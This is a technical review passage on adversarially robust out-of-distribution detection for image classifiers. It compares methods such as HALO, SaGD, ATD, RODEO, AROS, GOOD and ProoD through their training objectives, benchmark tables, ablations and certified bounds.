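CIFAR-100 is much harder. When both familiar images and outliers were attacked, no method in the comparison reached an AUC of 50, the score of a detector that refuses everything. The outlier terms also stopped helping against this attacker, with an average AUC of 30.0 for TRADES and 30.1 for the full HALO. They still raised the AUC on clean outliers from 69.5 to 77.2. With Tiny ImageNet as the familiar set, HALO stayed below 50 on all five outlier sets, even with perturbations limited to 2/255.

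The number of classes explains only part of this. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues kept just 25 of CIFAR-100's classes, HALO's AUC against CIFAR-10 rose from 24.1 to 30.7 with both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images attacked, still far below chance. They suspect that the dataset's size or diversity matters more. Near outliers may be part of the difficulty, since a network has to stay confident on perturbed images of CIFAR-100's pickup trucks but not on perturbed images of CIFAR-10's trucks.

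### Searching for flat regions of the loss

SaGD, the sharpness-aware defence of Li and colleagues, trains on perturbed familiar images and uses no outliers. It tries to arrange the features of these images so compactly that unfamiliar images fall outside. The network maps each image into two curved spaces. One is the surface of a sphere, where images gather around a centre for their class, and the other is a hyperbolic space, which suits classes that form a hierarchy. The detection score is the distance to the k-th nearest training image, as in the nearest-neighbour method of Sun and colleagues.

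Li and colleagues argue that perturbed images make the training loss rugged, so that a small change in the weights can raise it sharply. Training then converges badly and the features suffer. They therefore look for weights θ where the loss is low and also flat. In ordinary uncurved coordinates, the sharpness they want to reduce is

$$\max_{\lVert\nu\rVert\le\rho}\, L(\theta+\nu) - L(\theta)$$

This is also a worst case, but ν changes the weights rather than the pixels. At each step, the optimiser moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

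The perturbed images come from Jitter, an attack that rescales the logits before the softmax and pushes the softmax output away from the correct label. Jitter adds random noise to its objective to vary the perturbations, and it shrinks a perturbation once the predicted label has changed.

On CIFAR-10, SaGD had a clean AUC of 95.8 averaged over six outlier sets. Under five attacks at 8/255, the AUC stayed between 93.0 and 95.8, and the FPR95 rose from 22.5% to at most 37.2%. On CIFAR-100, the clean AUC was 87.3, and it rose slightly under four of the five attacks.

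That last result casts doubt on the test, because an attacker who targets the detection score can always leave an image unchanged and so should never help the detector. All five attacks are standard ways of changing a classifier's label, and Li and colleagues describe no version aimed at the nearest-neighbour score. They also ran AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, which left an AUC of 93.0, but it was also built to fool classifiers. SaGD's figures therefore aren't comparable with HALO's. ATD's results show how much the test matters. Its AUC under PGD was 79.6 in Li and colleagues' experiment and 48.9 in the HALO comparison with both sides attacked, although the two experiments also used different outliers.

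In SaGD's own ablations, removing the search for flat regions lowered the average AUC only from 94.8 to 94.5, though the FPR95 rose from 27.7% to 32.4%. Removing the perturbed training images lowered the AUC to 80.4. When Li and colleagues replaced Jitter with PGD as the training attack, the clean AUC dropped to 60.3, so the defence depends on the choice of attack in a way that flatness alone doesn't explain.

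### The price in computing time and clean performance

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Ten steps plus the weight update take about eleven such pairs of passes per batch, while outlier exposure takes one. ALOE at 1/255 uses only two PGD steps. HALO's small network took an hour and a quarter to train on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor, and a longer run with extra data took 23 hours. These times are manageable because the images are small. Only training needs the extra computation, and the finished network scores an input as quickly as any other network of its size.

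The loss of accuracy depends strongly on the perturbation radius. At 1/255, Chen and colleagues found that ALOE lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.1% to 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.3% to 71.6% on CIFAR-100. At 8/255, HALO correctly classified only 84.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 47.6% of those perturbed by AutoAttack. That is a large loss of clean accuracy for an operator who expects few attacks.

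Detection of ordinary outliers also gets worse. HALO's clean AUC of 91.1 is the best among the methods that withstand attacks on both sides, but plain outlier exposure reached 96.6 in the same comparison. Doubling the weight β from 3 to 6 helped HALO when both sides were under attack but hurt it when only one side was.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured this side effect for ordinary adversarial training, which uses no training outliers. They tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 networks of the same design, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, using unperturbed outliers from eight datasets. Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy and detection both fell as the training radius grew. Between a radius of zero and the largest l2 radius, accuracy dropped from about 76% to 56%, and the AUC from about 89 to 74.

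Detection worsened most with confidence scores, which fits Krumpl and colleagues' observation that adversarial training shrinks the gaps between logits. It worsened less with distance scores such as nearest neighbours. A distance score is therefore worth trying first with an adversarially trained classifier, at least for unperturbed outliers.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues added HALO's helper term because earlier work had found that more accurate classifiers detect outliers better. Krumpl and colleagues found that this holds only up to the accuracy of a standard network. Recipes that raised accuracy further tended to make detection slightly worse. Adversarially trained networks are less accurate than standard ones, so they fall within the range where higher accuracy goes with better detection, and this reason for the helper term still holds.

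### Dependence on the training outliers

An attacker can start from any kind of outlier, but training can only perturb those in the training set. Protection against other outliers depends on how well the network generalises. In the HALO comparison, the training outliers came from a set built much like the Tiny ImageNet test set, but with different images. Plain outlier exposure had a clean AUC of 99.97 on Tiny ImageNet and 90.6 on CIFAR-100, which suggests that it benefited from the resemblance between the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet.

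ATOM's average clean AUC was 96.7 with those training outliers, but 88.2 in Li and colleagues' experiment, which used photographs of food instead. The test sets also differed, so the training outliers may account for only part of the gap.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested a variant of HALO with a helper term for outliers as well, which lets the network's output change more freely just outside the perturbation ball. The average AUC when both familiar images and outliers were attacked fell from 60.4 to 51.1. Their explanation is that familiar images at test time closely resemble the training images, so a narrow margin is enough for them, while outliers at test time may look nothing like the training outliers. The wide margin that adversarial training leaves around outliers seems useful because it extends low confidence to images that the training collection doesn't contain.

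## Can generated outliers replace a collected set in robust training?

Training on perturbed outliers needs a supply of outliers, and a collected set can be unsuitable in two ways. First, it may be too unlike the familiar images. In *RODEO* (2025, first presented in 2024), Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues retrained ALOE and ATD on CIFAR-10, replacing the Tiny ImageNet outliers with house numbers, handwritten digits or Gaussian noise. Both detectors became worse at recognising CIFAR-100 images as outliers, especially under attack. A network can tell digits from photographs by crude differences, such as a plain black background, which don't help it tell a CIFAR-100 pickup truck from a CIFAR-10 truck.

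The collected set may also contain classes the network is meant to recognize. A truck among the training outliers teaches a CIFAR-10 network to treat trucks as outliers, and adversarial training extends the mistake to every perturbed version of that image within the attack budget. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) point out in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* that screening the images takes a lot of work. ATD, RODEO and AROS generate outliers instead.

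### ATD: a generator that competes with the detector

ATD, from Azizmalayeri and colleagues, trains two networks against each other. A generator G turns random numbers z into fake outliers, and a discriminator D tries to tell them from familiar inputs. D's output, between 0 and 1, is the detection score. Both networks work on features, which have fewer dimensions than images and are easier to imitate. The features $h(x)$ come from a classifier already trained with HAT, a form of adversarial training that gives up less accuracy than usual. The objective is

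$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Big[\log\min_{\delta}D(h(x+\delta))\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\log\big(1-\max_{\delta}D(h(x'+\delta))\big)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\Big]$$

D learns to give high scores to perturbed familiar images and low scores to perturbed real outliers and generated features. G affects only the last term, and it learns to produce features that D scores highly. Azizmalayeri and colleagues don't perturb these features, because G is already trained to fool D with them.

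ATD still uses a collected set, photographs of food, in the middle term. With α = 0.5, these photographs count as much as the generated features. ATD also needs images of house numbers as a validation set, to pick the best version of D during training. Picking a version matters because a perfect generator would reproduce the familiar features exactly, and D could then only guess.

The experimenters attacked ATD with 100 steps of PGD at 8/255. The table gives the AUC averaged over eight outlier sets.

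| Familiar set | Clean | Familiar images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.7 | 73.4 | 73.9 | 55.3 |

With both sides attacked, the best competitors reached 41.5 and 36.3. Both were HAT classifiers that had seen no outliers in training.

In the ablations on CIFAR-10, replacing the robust features with those of a normally trained network lowered the AUC from 69.3 to 2.9. Training D without perturbations lowered it to 51.1, and generating whole images instead of features lowered it to 56.0 or less. None of these variants removes the generator, so the ablations don't show how much the generated outliers contribute. Most of the gain could come from the robust features and the perturbed food photographs.

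### The argument for outliers near the data

Mirzaei and colleagues argue that training outliers should be close to the familiar images, varied, and clearly outside the familiar classes. They cite earlier findings that, for classifiers, examples near the boundary between classes improve robustness and adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training. Closeness should also matter more under attack for a geometric reason. An ordinary detector only has to place each outlier beyond the boundary, while a robust one has to place the whole ball of allowed perturbations around the outlier beyond it, which leaves less room for a misplaced boundary.

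Their theoretical example uses Gaussian data, and one dimension is enough to show how it works. Familiar inputs are centred at 0, test outliers at a and training outliers at b, all with standard deviation 1. The best boundary between the familiar inputs and the training outliers lies halfway between them, at b/2. An attacker then moves every input by ε towards the wrong side. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, the average error on familiar inputs and test outliers is

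$$\tfrac12\Big[1-\Phi\big(\tfrac{b}{2}-\varepsilon\big)\Big]+\tfrac12\Big[1-\Phi\big(a-\tfrac{b}{2}-\varepsilon\big)\Big]$$

Mirzaei and colleagues prove that, for small ε, the error grows with b if the training outliers are at least as far out as the test outliers (b ≥ a). The table uses a = 4 and adds b = 2, a case that doesn't meet this condition.

| Centre of training outliers | Boundary | Error without attack | Error with ε = 0.5 |
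|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 8.0% | 15.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 3 | 8.0% | 15.7% |
| 8 | 4 | 25.0% | 34.6% |

Training outliers at a distance of 2 are as bad as those at 6, because at 2 the boundary cuts into the familiar data. Moving training outliers closer helps only until they are as near as the test outliers, and nobody knows that distance in advance. Moving them from 4 to 8 adds 22.7 points of error on clean inputs and 27.9 points under attack, so the example only weakly supports the idea that closeness matters more for robust detection.

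A bigger difficulty is that all of this error comes from where the boundary lies. The score ranks inputs by their position on the line, and b doesn't change that ranking, so the AUC under attack is 98.3 in every row of the table. An operator who sets the threshold from familiar inputs, as is usual, would also get the same detector each time. The example therefore can't explain RODEO's reported gains, which are in AUC.

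A companion theorem about variety avoids this problem, because the variety of the training outliers does change the ranking, and so the AUC. If all training outliers lie in one direction from the familiar data, the detector flags inputs only in that direction, and it rates a test outlier on the opposite side as more familiar than the familiar data. Training outliers spread evenly over a sphere around the data produce a spherical boundary, which works in every direction. Close outliers may mainly affect how a deep network learns its features, which neither theorem covers.

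### RODEO: turning training images into outliers

RODEO edits the training images until they show something else. It works in five steps:

1. Word2Vec, a model that places related words close together, supplies the 1,000 words nearest to each class label. For "screw", one of them is "nail".
2. RODEO discards words that CLIP, the network that matches images with text, places too close to the familiar label. It adds phrases for damaged objects, such as "a photo of a broken screw".
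3. It adds noise to a training image, up to 60% of the way to pure noise, and a diffusion model removes the noise in small steps while CLIP steers the result towards one of the outlier labels.
4. It discards the new image if CLIP still finds it too similar to the original label.
5. It trains a classifier with an extra class for the generated images, perturbing familiar and generated images alike with ten steps of PGD.

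In the third step, the diffusion model proposes a slightly cleaner image with mean μ and covariance Σ. RODEO shifts the mean to

$$\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\cos\big(E_I(x_t),\,E_T(w)\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the current noisy image, w the outlier label, $E_I$ and $E_T$ CLIP's image and text encoders, and s the strength of the steering. Because the process starts from a training image, the result keeps much of its style and layout. The amount of noise is random, which adds variety.

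In the fifth step, the classifier is trained to minimise the worst-case loss that ALOE applies to familiar images, with generated images labelled y = K + 1. As in ATOM, the detector rejects an image if the probability of class K + 1 is high.

RODEO needs no collected outliers, but its image generator was trained on 67 million images, so it still depends on data collected earlier. The user must also be able to name the familiar classes. Generating about 10,000 small images took an hour on RTX 3090 graphics cards.

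Mirzaei and colleagues attacked familiar images and outliers with PGD, using 1,000 steps and ten random starts. They limited perturbations to 8/255 for small images and 2/255 for large ones. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, RODEO had an AUC of 93.2 on clean images and 69.5 under attack, averaged over nine outlier sets. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 88.1 and 64.7. AutoAttack and an adaptive version of it gave nearly the same results.

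The paper's detailed results list average scores under attack of 68.4 and 53.6 for ATD, but these leave out the hardest outlier set. Including that set lowers them to 64.9 and 49.0 over the same nine sets used for RODEO, so RODEO's lead is larger than the published averages suggest. RODEO still fails on the outliers that most resemble the familiar images. Under attack, its CIFAR-10 detector scored 88.7 on flowers but 46.3 on Tiny ImageNet and 37.8 on CIFAR-100, both worse than guessing.

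The ablations use the same adversarial training with different sources of outliers. Each test treats one class as familiar and the rest as outliers. "Blends" are mixtures of ImageNet pictures and familiar images, and Head-CT contains brain scans with and without bleeding. Each cell gives the clean AUC, then the AUC under attack.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | Head-CT |
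|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 64.4 / 15.2 | 54.6 / 11.9 | 60.1 / 11.6 | 59.0 / 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 87.3 / 69.3 | 79.6 / 64.5 | 90.0 / 42.8 | 61.8 / 1.3 |
| Blends | 59.4 / 30.8 | 56.1 / 27.1 | 59.6 / 1.7 | 54.4 / 20.6 |
| RODEO | 87.4 / 70.2 | 79.6 / 61.3 | 99.4 / 94.6 | 87.3 / 68.6 |

ImageNet pictures work about as well as generated outliers for everyday photographs, but they fail for digits and brain scans, and do much worse under attack. On Head-CT, replacing them with RODEO's generated images raises the AUC by 25.5 points on clean inputs and 67.3 points under attack. This is better evidence than the Gaussian example that suitable outliers matter more for robust detection than for clean detection, although RODEO's images differ from ImageNet's in variety as well as in closeness to the in-distribution data.

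The blends show that closeness alone isn't enough. Mirzaei and colleagues measured closeness and variety with a single score, and the CIFAR-10 blends scored slightly higher than plain ImageNet pictures (3.34 against 3.21). Yet training with the blends gave an AUC of only 30.8 under attack. A blend still partly shows the familiar object, so the network learns to reject something it should accept.

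Generated outliers also gave no protection if the detector wasn't trained on perturbed inputs. On CIFAR-10, a RODEO detector trained this way had an AUC of 93.1 on clean inputs and 0.0 under attack.

### AROS: stable points in feature space

AROS, from Mirzaei and Mathis, generates outliers as feature vectors rather than as images or words. It trains a classifier on perturbed familiar images, removes the last layer, and fits a Gaussian to each class's features. It then samples from these Gaussians and uses the samples whose density is below a cut-off, such as 0.001, as fake outliers.

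A fixed cut-off may not separate samples well when there are many features. With 500 independent features of variance 1, a typical sample has a density of about $10^{-308}$, so practically every sample would fall below the cut-off and pass. With much smaller variances, almost none would. Mirzaei and Mathis report that AROS performs consistently across cut-offs.

The features then enter a neural ordinary differential equation, a network $v$ that specifies how a point moves over time:

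$$\frac{dz}{dt} = v(z),\qquad z(0)=h(x)$$

AROS follows the point until t = 5. A point with $v(z)=0$ stays where it is, and it is stable if nearby points move towards it. In one dimension, for example, $v(z) = -2(z-3)$ has a stable point at 3. If an attacker shifts the starting position from 3 to 3.1, its distance from 3 shrinks as $0.1\,e^{-2t}$ and is about 0.000005 at t = 5.

In many dimensions, stability depends on the matrix J of derivatives of $v$. Small disturbances die out if all of J's eigenvalues have negative real parts. It is sufficient that every diagonal entry is negative and larger in size than the other entries in its row combined. AROS encourages this with the loss

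$$\ell_{\text{CE}}+\gamma_1\lVert v(r)\rVert_2+\gamma_2\exp\Big(-\sum_i J_{ii}\Big)+\gamma_3\exp\Big(\sum_i\Big(-|J_{ii}|+\sum_{j\neq i}|J_{ij}|\Big)\Big)$$

where r is the feature vector of a familiar image or a fake outlier. The first term is the cross-entropy for telling the two apart, the second makes r nearly stationary, and the last makes the diagonal entries dominate. As printed, the third term pushes the diagonal entries upwards, although the theorem needs them to be negative, so its minus sign is probably a misprint. A final layer with orthogonal weights keeps the stable points of familiar inputs and outliers apart, and it outputs the probability that serves as the score.

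These theorems cover only disturbances close to a stable point, and nothing in AROS limits how far a change of 8/255 can move the features. The theorems therefore don't protect against every change of that size. If the attacker pushes the features close enough to a stable point of the other kind, the equation moves them to that point.

Mirzaei and Mathis attacked both familiar and outlier images using PGD with 1,000 steps and ten random starts. They limited perturbations to 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table gives their clean and attacked AUCs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set.

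| Outliers | ATD | RODEO | AROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 82.0 / 37.1 | 75.6 / 37.8 | 88.2 / 80.1 |
| SVHN | 87.9 / 39.0 | 83.0 / 38.2 | 93.0 / 86.4 |
| LSUN | 96.0 / 68.1 | 99.0 / 85.1 | 90.6 / 82.4 |

With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, two versions of AutoAttack lowered AROS's AUC a little further, to 78.9 and 76.4. With ImageNet as the familiar set and surface textures as the outliers, the AUC was 78.3 without an attack and 69.2 under attack.

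AROS more than doubles its predecessors' AUC under attack on near outliers, but according to its ablations, little of this gain comes from the fake outliers. The next table shows the effect of changing one part at a time, with CIFAR-100 as outliers.

| Version | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Full AROS | 88.2 | 80.1 |
| Cross-entropy only, no stability terms | 81.4 | 17.6 |
| Normally trained classifier | 90.1 | 56.7 |
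| Ordinary final layer | 85.6 | 67.3 |
| Random noise as fake features | 85.3 | 76.5 |
| Food photographs added to the fake features | 90.4 | 81.6 |

Replacing AROS's generated outliers with random noise in feature space, unrelated to the familiar data, lowers its score under attack by only 3.6 points, while removing the stability terms lowers it by 62.5. The AROS results therefore don't support the argument for using outliers close to the familiar data. Its reported robustness depends almost entirely on the differential equation. The equation's contraction also shrinks the gradients that PGD follows, so gradient masking could explain part of the result.

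### How far others have repeated the results

Many of the AROS paper's figures for ATD and RODEO, including those against CIFAR-100 and LSUN, match the RODEO paper to the decimal, so the comparison is not a fresh test of either method. Some of the figures are also wrong. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, the entries for ALOE and ATD on LSUN and iSUN repeat the CIFAR-10 results, which makes both methods look better than they did in the RODEO paper. Hossein Mirzaei is the first author of both the AROS and RODEO papers, and Azizmalayeri, who led the work on ATD, is a co-author of RODEO.

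The HALO experiments by Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested ATD more independently. When both inliers and outliers were attacked, ATD's average AUC was 48.9, or 59.1 with extra training images, compared with 69.3 in the original ATD paper. The outlier sets differed, so these results don't contradict the original one, but they suggest that averaging over mostly far outliers makes ATD look stronger.

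### Defects and scans

Generated outliers are most useful where real ones are scarce. A factory has many pictures of good parts and few of broken ones, and a new defect may not resemble any of the broken ones. Defect detectors usually learn from normal images alone. One of them, PatchCore, had an AUC of 99.6 on clean images from MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of manufactured items, but Mirzaei and colleagues reduced it to 6.5 with perturbations of 2/255.

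RODEO did much better on medical images at the same radius, with AUCs under attack of 68.6 on Head-CT, 68.4 on brain MRI scans and 58.3 on chest images of Covid-19 patients. On MVTec-AD it reached only 14.9, compared with 24.0 for the older detector by Lo and colleagues, which projects an autoencoder's code onto principal components. RODEO's outliers may not have resembled most of the products. Only 9% of the normal MVTec-AD images had a generated image close by in feature space, compared with 83% on Head-CT.

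Two methods from 2025 make artificial defects without relying on class names. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) introduces COBRA, which distorts normal images heavily enough that they count as abnormal. It then trains with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of some pairs of images together and pushes others apart. The standard version pushes normal images apart from each other, although they belong on the same side of the boundary, and adversarial training with it did not produce a robust detector. COBRA instead pushes normal images away from distorted ones, while the attacker tries to do the reverse.

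*PatchGuard* (2025) places its artificial defects on the object rather than the background and records where each one is. This lets a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, learn to detect and locate defects even when the image is perturbed. On industrial and medical images under attack, the paper reports gains over earlier methods of 53.2% in detection and 68.5% in localisation. The work comes from Sharif University of Technology, like ATD and most of RODEO, so it extends that group's approach but does not test it independently.

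## Can robustness be certified within a perturbation ball?

Robustness figures for adversarial training depend on the attack used to measure them. For example, AROS had an AUC of 80.1 on CIFAR-100 images perturbed with PGD, but PGD may have missed perturbations that would have fooled the detector. A certificate removes this doubt because it gives a proven upper bound on the scores in the perturbation ball, which holds for any attack within that ball, including those invented later.

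Such a bound is useful only if it is lower than the scores of many familiar images. The bound is rarely that low for a normally trained network, so most certified detectors include it in their training.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel value with the interval of values an attacker could give it, then works out which values each unit of the network could take, layer by layer. A unit's weighted sum is highest when the inputs with positive weights are at the top of their intervals and those with negative weights are at the bottom. Let $W_+$ be a layer's weight matrix with the negative entries set to zero, and $W_-$ the same matrix with the positive entries set to zero. The upper and lower bounds after layer $l$ are then

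$$\overline{x}^{(l)} = \sigma\big(W_+\overline{x}^{(l-1)} + W_-\underline{x}^{(l-1)} + b\big),\qquad \underline{x}^{(l)} = \sigma\big(W_+\underline{x}^{(l-1)} + W_-\overline{x}^{(l-1)} + b\big)$$

where σ is the ReLU function and $b$ holds the layer's constants.

Suppose a network has two inputs, one hidden unit and one output. The inputs are 0.5 and 0.2, the attacker can change each by up to 0.1, and the hidden unit's weights are 1 and −2.

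1. The inputs lie in [0.4, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.3].
2. The weighted sum is at most 0.6 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 and at least 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.2.
3. After the ReLU, the hidden value h lies in [0, 0.4].
4. The output is 0.5 − 2h, which lies between −0.3 and 0.5.

If the output is the logit of a detector that separates familiar inputs from outliers, the probability of "familiar" is at most $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or 62%, anywhere in the ball. Without an attack, the probability is 57%.

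The bound is exact here, but it usually isn't in larger networks, because the intervals don't capture how the units' values depend on each other. Suppose the network had two identical hidden units and its output were the first minus the second. The true output would always be zero, but interval bound propagation allows the first unit to be 0.4 while the second is 0, so its upper bound is 0.4.

Such errors grow from layer to layer. If a unit has 128 inputs with weights of size 0.1, its interval before the ReLU is 12.8 times as wide as each input's interval. After a few layers of a normally trained network, the upper bound on confidence is usually about 100%. But the bounds take little compute and have gradients, so a network can be trained to keep the intervals narrow.

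### GOOD: bounds on every logit difference

Bitterwolf and colleagues used this method to train GOOD, the network with a proven confidence limit around the chimpanzee photograph. A class's probability depends only on how far its logit lies above or below the others. If $\overline{D}_{kl}$ is an upper bound on $f_k - f_l$ over the whole ball, then

$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\text{Conf}(x') \;\le\; \max_k\,\frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-\overline{D}_{kl}}}$$

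With ten classes, if no logit can exceed any other by more than 1, the confidence is at most 23%. If the difference can be as large as 3, the limit rises to 69%.

GOOD bounds each difference between logits directly, which gives a tighter bound than bounding the two logits separately. Suppose two logits are 3h and 2h, with h between 0 and 1. Separate bounds allow a difference of up to 3 − 0 = 3, but the actual difference is h, which is at most 1.

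For each training outlier, the loss takes the largest of these bounds:

$$\log\Big(\tfrac12\big(\max_{k,l}\overline{D}_{kl}\big)^2 + 1\Big)$$

The loss reaches zero only when all logits are provably equal throughout the ball. It uses a logarithm because the bounds can start out several orders of magnitude larger than the loss on familiar images. With the logarithm, a bound of 1,000 gives a loss of 13 instead of 500,000, while for small bounds the loss is close to half the square of the bound. Training starts with a small radius and a small weight on this loss and increases both gradually, because applying the full loss from the start would make the network predict equal probabilities for every input.

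On CIFAR-10, applying this loss to every training outlier lowered the network's confidence on familiar images as well as on the outliers. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images and still included CIFAR-10 classes after filtering, so the loss conflicted with the classification task.

The quantile version avoids part of this conflict. It applies the worst-case loss only to the outliers in each batch for which that loss is lowest. For the rest, it trains the model to have low confidence only on the unperturbed image. GOOD80, for instance, applies the worst-case loss to 102 of the 128 outliers in a batch.

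The table shows the effect of this choice when CIFAR-10 is the familiar set, CIFAR-100 supplies the outliers and the radius is 0.01.

| Outliers with worst-case loss | Clean AUC | Attacked AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.9 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| 40% | 89.6 | 38.2 | 24.8 |
| 80% | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| 90% | 81.7 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| 100% | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

Bitterwolf and colleagues consider GOOD80 the best compromise. It classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, nearly matching the 90.7% of an outlier-exposed network with the same architecture. But its mean confidence on CIFAR-10 images was 64.1%, and the mean proven limit on its confidence for CIFAR-100 outliers was 64.4%. Because these values are so close, the guarantee can't separate most CIFAR-10 images from attacked outliers.

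### House numbers and handwritten letters

GOOD did much better when the familiar images were house numbers. With the worst-case loss on all outliers and a radius of 0.03, the guaranteed AUC was 97.3 against CIFAR-100, 98.1 against CIFAR-10 and 98.9 against LSUN classrooms. Accuracy was 96.3%, slightly above the 95.5% of normal training. House numbers look very different from other photographs, so the conflict that arises when training on CIFAR-10 doesn't arise here. The lowest guaranteed AUC was 73.5, for smooth noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that its soft shapes resemble the smooth features of house-number images.

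With handwritten digits as the in-distribution set, GOOD's guarantee was very weak for letters, which were not in its training data. GOOD separated unaltered letters from digits with an AUC of 99.0, the best of all the methods compared, but its guaranteed AUC at a radius of 0.3 was only 3.3. Its mean confidence on letters was 27.1%, but the mean proven upper limit on confidence was 99.2%.

The attack reduced the AUC to 53.8, so the worst-case AUC could be between 3.3 and 53.8. A loose proof may explain some of the gap, but the task is also hard. Some handwritten letters, such as "l" and "i", are indistinguishable from digits even without an attack, and a change of 0.3 in every pixel is large. At the same radius, GOOD's guaranteed AUC was 78.0 for pictures of clothing and 99.4 for greyscale CIFAR-10 images.

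Certifying low confidence around outliers reduces accuracy less than certifying correct labels around familiar images. Bitterwolf and colleagues compare GOOD with a classifier that used interval bounds to certify labels. That classifier reached 71.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, while GOOD80 reached 90.1% at the slightly larger radius of 0.01. A network can be nearly flat around outliers and still vary sharply among familiar images, where it has to distinguish classes such as cats and dogs.

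GOOD's accuracy is still about five points below that of a modern network, because interval bounds work well only for fairly shallow networks. GOOD also scales badly with the number of classes, because the number of logit pairs to bound grows with the square of that number, from 100 for ten classes to 10,000 for a hundred. When Meinke and colleagues trained GOOD on CIFAR-100 with the settings used for CIFAR-10, its accuracy stayed below 25%.

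### ProoD: a separate network for the proof

Meinke and colleagues avoid both problems by giving the classification and the proof to different networks. ProoD has an ordinary classifier with probabilities $p_k(x)$ and a small discriminator that outputs the probability $q(x)$ that an input is familiar. It combines them as

$$\hat p_k(x) = q(x)\,p_k(x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K}$$

CCU uses the same kind of mixture as ProoD, but with Gaussian densities in pixel space instead of a discriminator. Neither mixture changes the predicted labels.

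An attacker may push the classifier's probability all the way to 1, but no further. The confidence therefore satisfies

$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\hat p_k(x') \;\le\; \frac1K + \frac{K-1}{K}\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} q(x')$$

and only the discriminator needs a proof. In the small network above, $q$ was at most 62%, so the confidence of a ten-class classifier would be at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.62, or 66%. The classifier can have any architecture.

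Training takes three steps:

1. **Train the discriminator.** If $g$ is its logit and $\overline{g}(z)$ the interval bound on $g$ in the ball around a training outlier $z$, training minimises
$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\log(1+e^{-g(x)})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\log(1+e^{\overline{g}(z)})\big]$$
Each outlier needs one bound instead of K². Familiar images stay unperturbed.
2. **Shift the discriminator's logit.** The loss above treats familiar images and worst-case outliers as equally common, which makes $q$ low for many familiar images. Adding a constant Δ to $g$ corrects this. A shift of 3 multiplies the odds of "familiar" by 20, as if there were 20 familiar inputs for every outlier.
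3. **Train the classifier.** The discriminator stays fixed while the classifier learns by outlier exposure, with the mixture $\hat p_k$ in place of $p_k$ in the loss.

The shift weakens the certificate. In the small network, it raises the bound on the logit from 0.5 to 3.5 and the limit on confidence from 66% to 97%. Meinke and colleagues therefore tested shifts from 0 to 6 on outliers of the kind used in training. Among the shifts with a better clean AUC than plain outlier exposure, they chose the one with the highest guaranteed AUC. They didn't learn the shift during training, because training would have made it large to raise confidence on familiar images, and the guarantee would have disappeared.

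### Low confidence far from the data

The discriminator has one more constraint, which addresses the overconfidence of ReLU networks on distant inputs. All the weights in its output layer must be negative. If $h_j(x)$ are the values of its last hidden layer, its logit is

$$g(x) = b - \sum_j a_j\,h_j(x),\qquad a_j>0$$

ReLU outputs are never negative, so every active hidden unit counts as evidence that the input is an outlier, and $g$ can never exceed $b$.

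As $\beta$ grows, the input $\beta x$ eventually stays in one linear region, where the hidden values are $h(\beta x) = \beta Ux + d$ for some fixed matrix $U$ and vector $d$. The hidden values are never negative, so no entry of $Ux$ is negative. The theorem assumes $Ux \neq 0$, so at least one entry is positive and the corresponding hidden value grows without limit. Then $g$ falls towards minus infinity, $q$ tends to 0, and the confidence tends to $1/K$.

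The small network, whose output weight is −2, shows why the condition is necessary. Along the direction (1, 0), the hidden value is β and the logit is 0.5 − 2β, so at β = 10 the confidence is almost at its minimum of 10%. Along (1, 1), the weighted sum is β − 2β = −β, so the hidden unit stays at zero, the logit stays at 0.5, and the confidence limit remains 66% at any distance.

ProoD's discriminator has 128 units in its last hidden layer, and all of them would have to stop growing for the condition to fail. Meinke and colleagues searched for directions where this happens by gradient ascent on $g$ far from the data. In all 100 directions they found, $q$ still decayed to zero. The search doesn't rule out exceptions, but even in an exceptional direction $g$ can't exceed $b$, so the confidence can't approach 100%.

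### What ProoD guarantees

Meinke and colleagues tested ProoD at a radius of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs of nine types of animal. The last two columns show results for the discriminator's probability used alone as the score.

| Familiar set | Outliers | ProoD, clean | ProoD, guaranteed | Discriminator, clean | Discriminator, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
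| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.8 | 46.1 | 62.9 | 57.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 98.3 | 53.3 | 72.6 | 65.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.6 | 17.3 | 56.1 | 52.1 |
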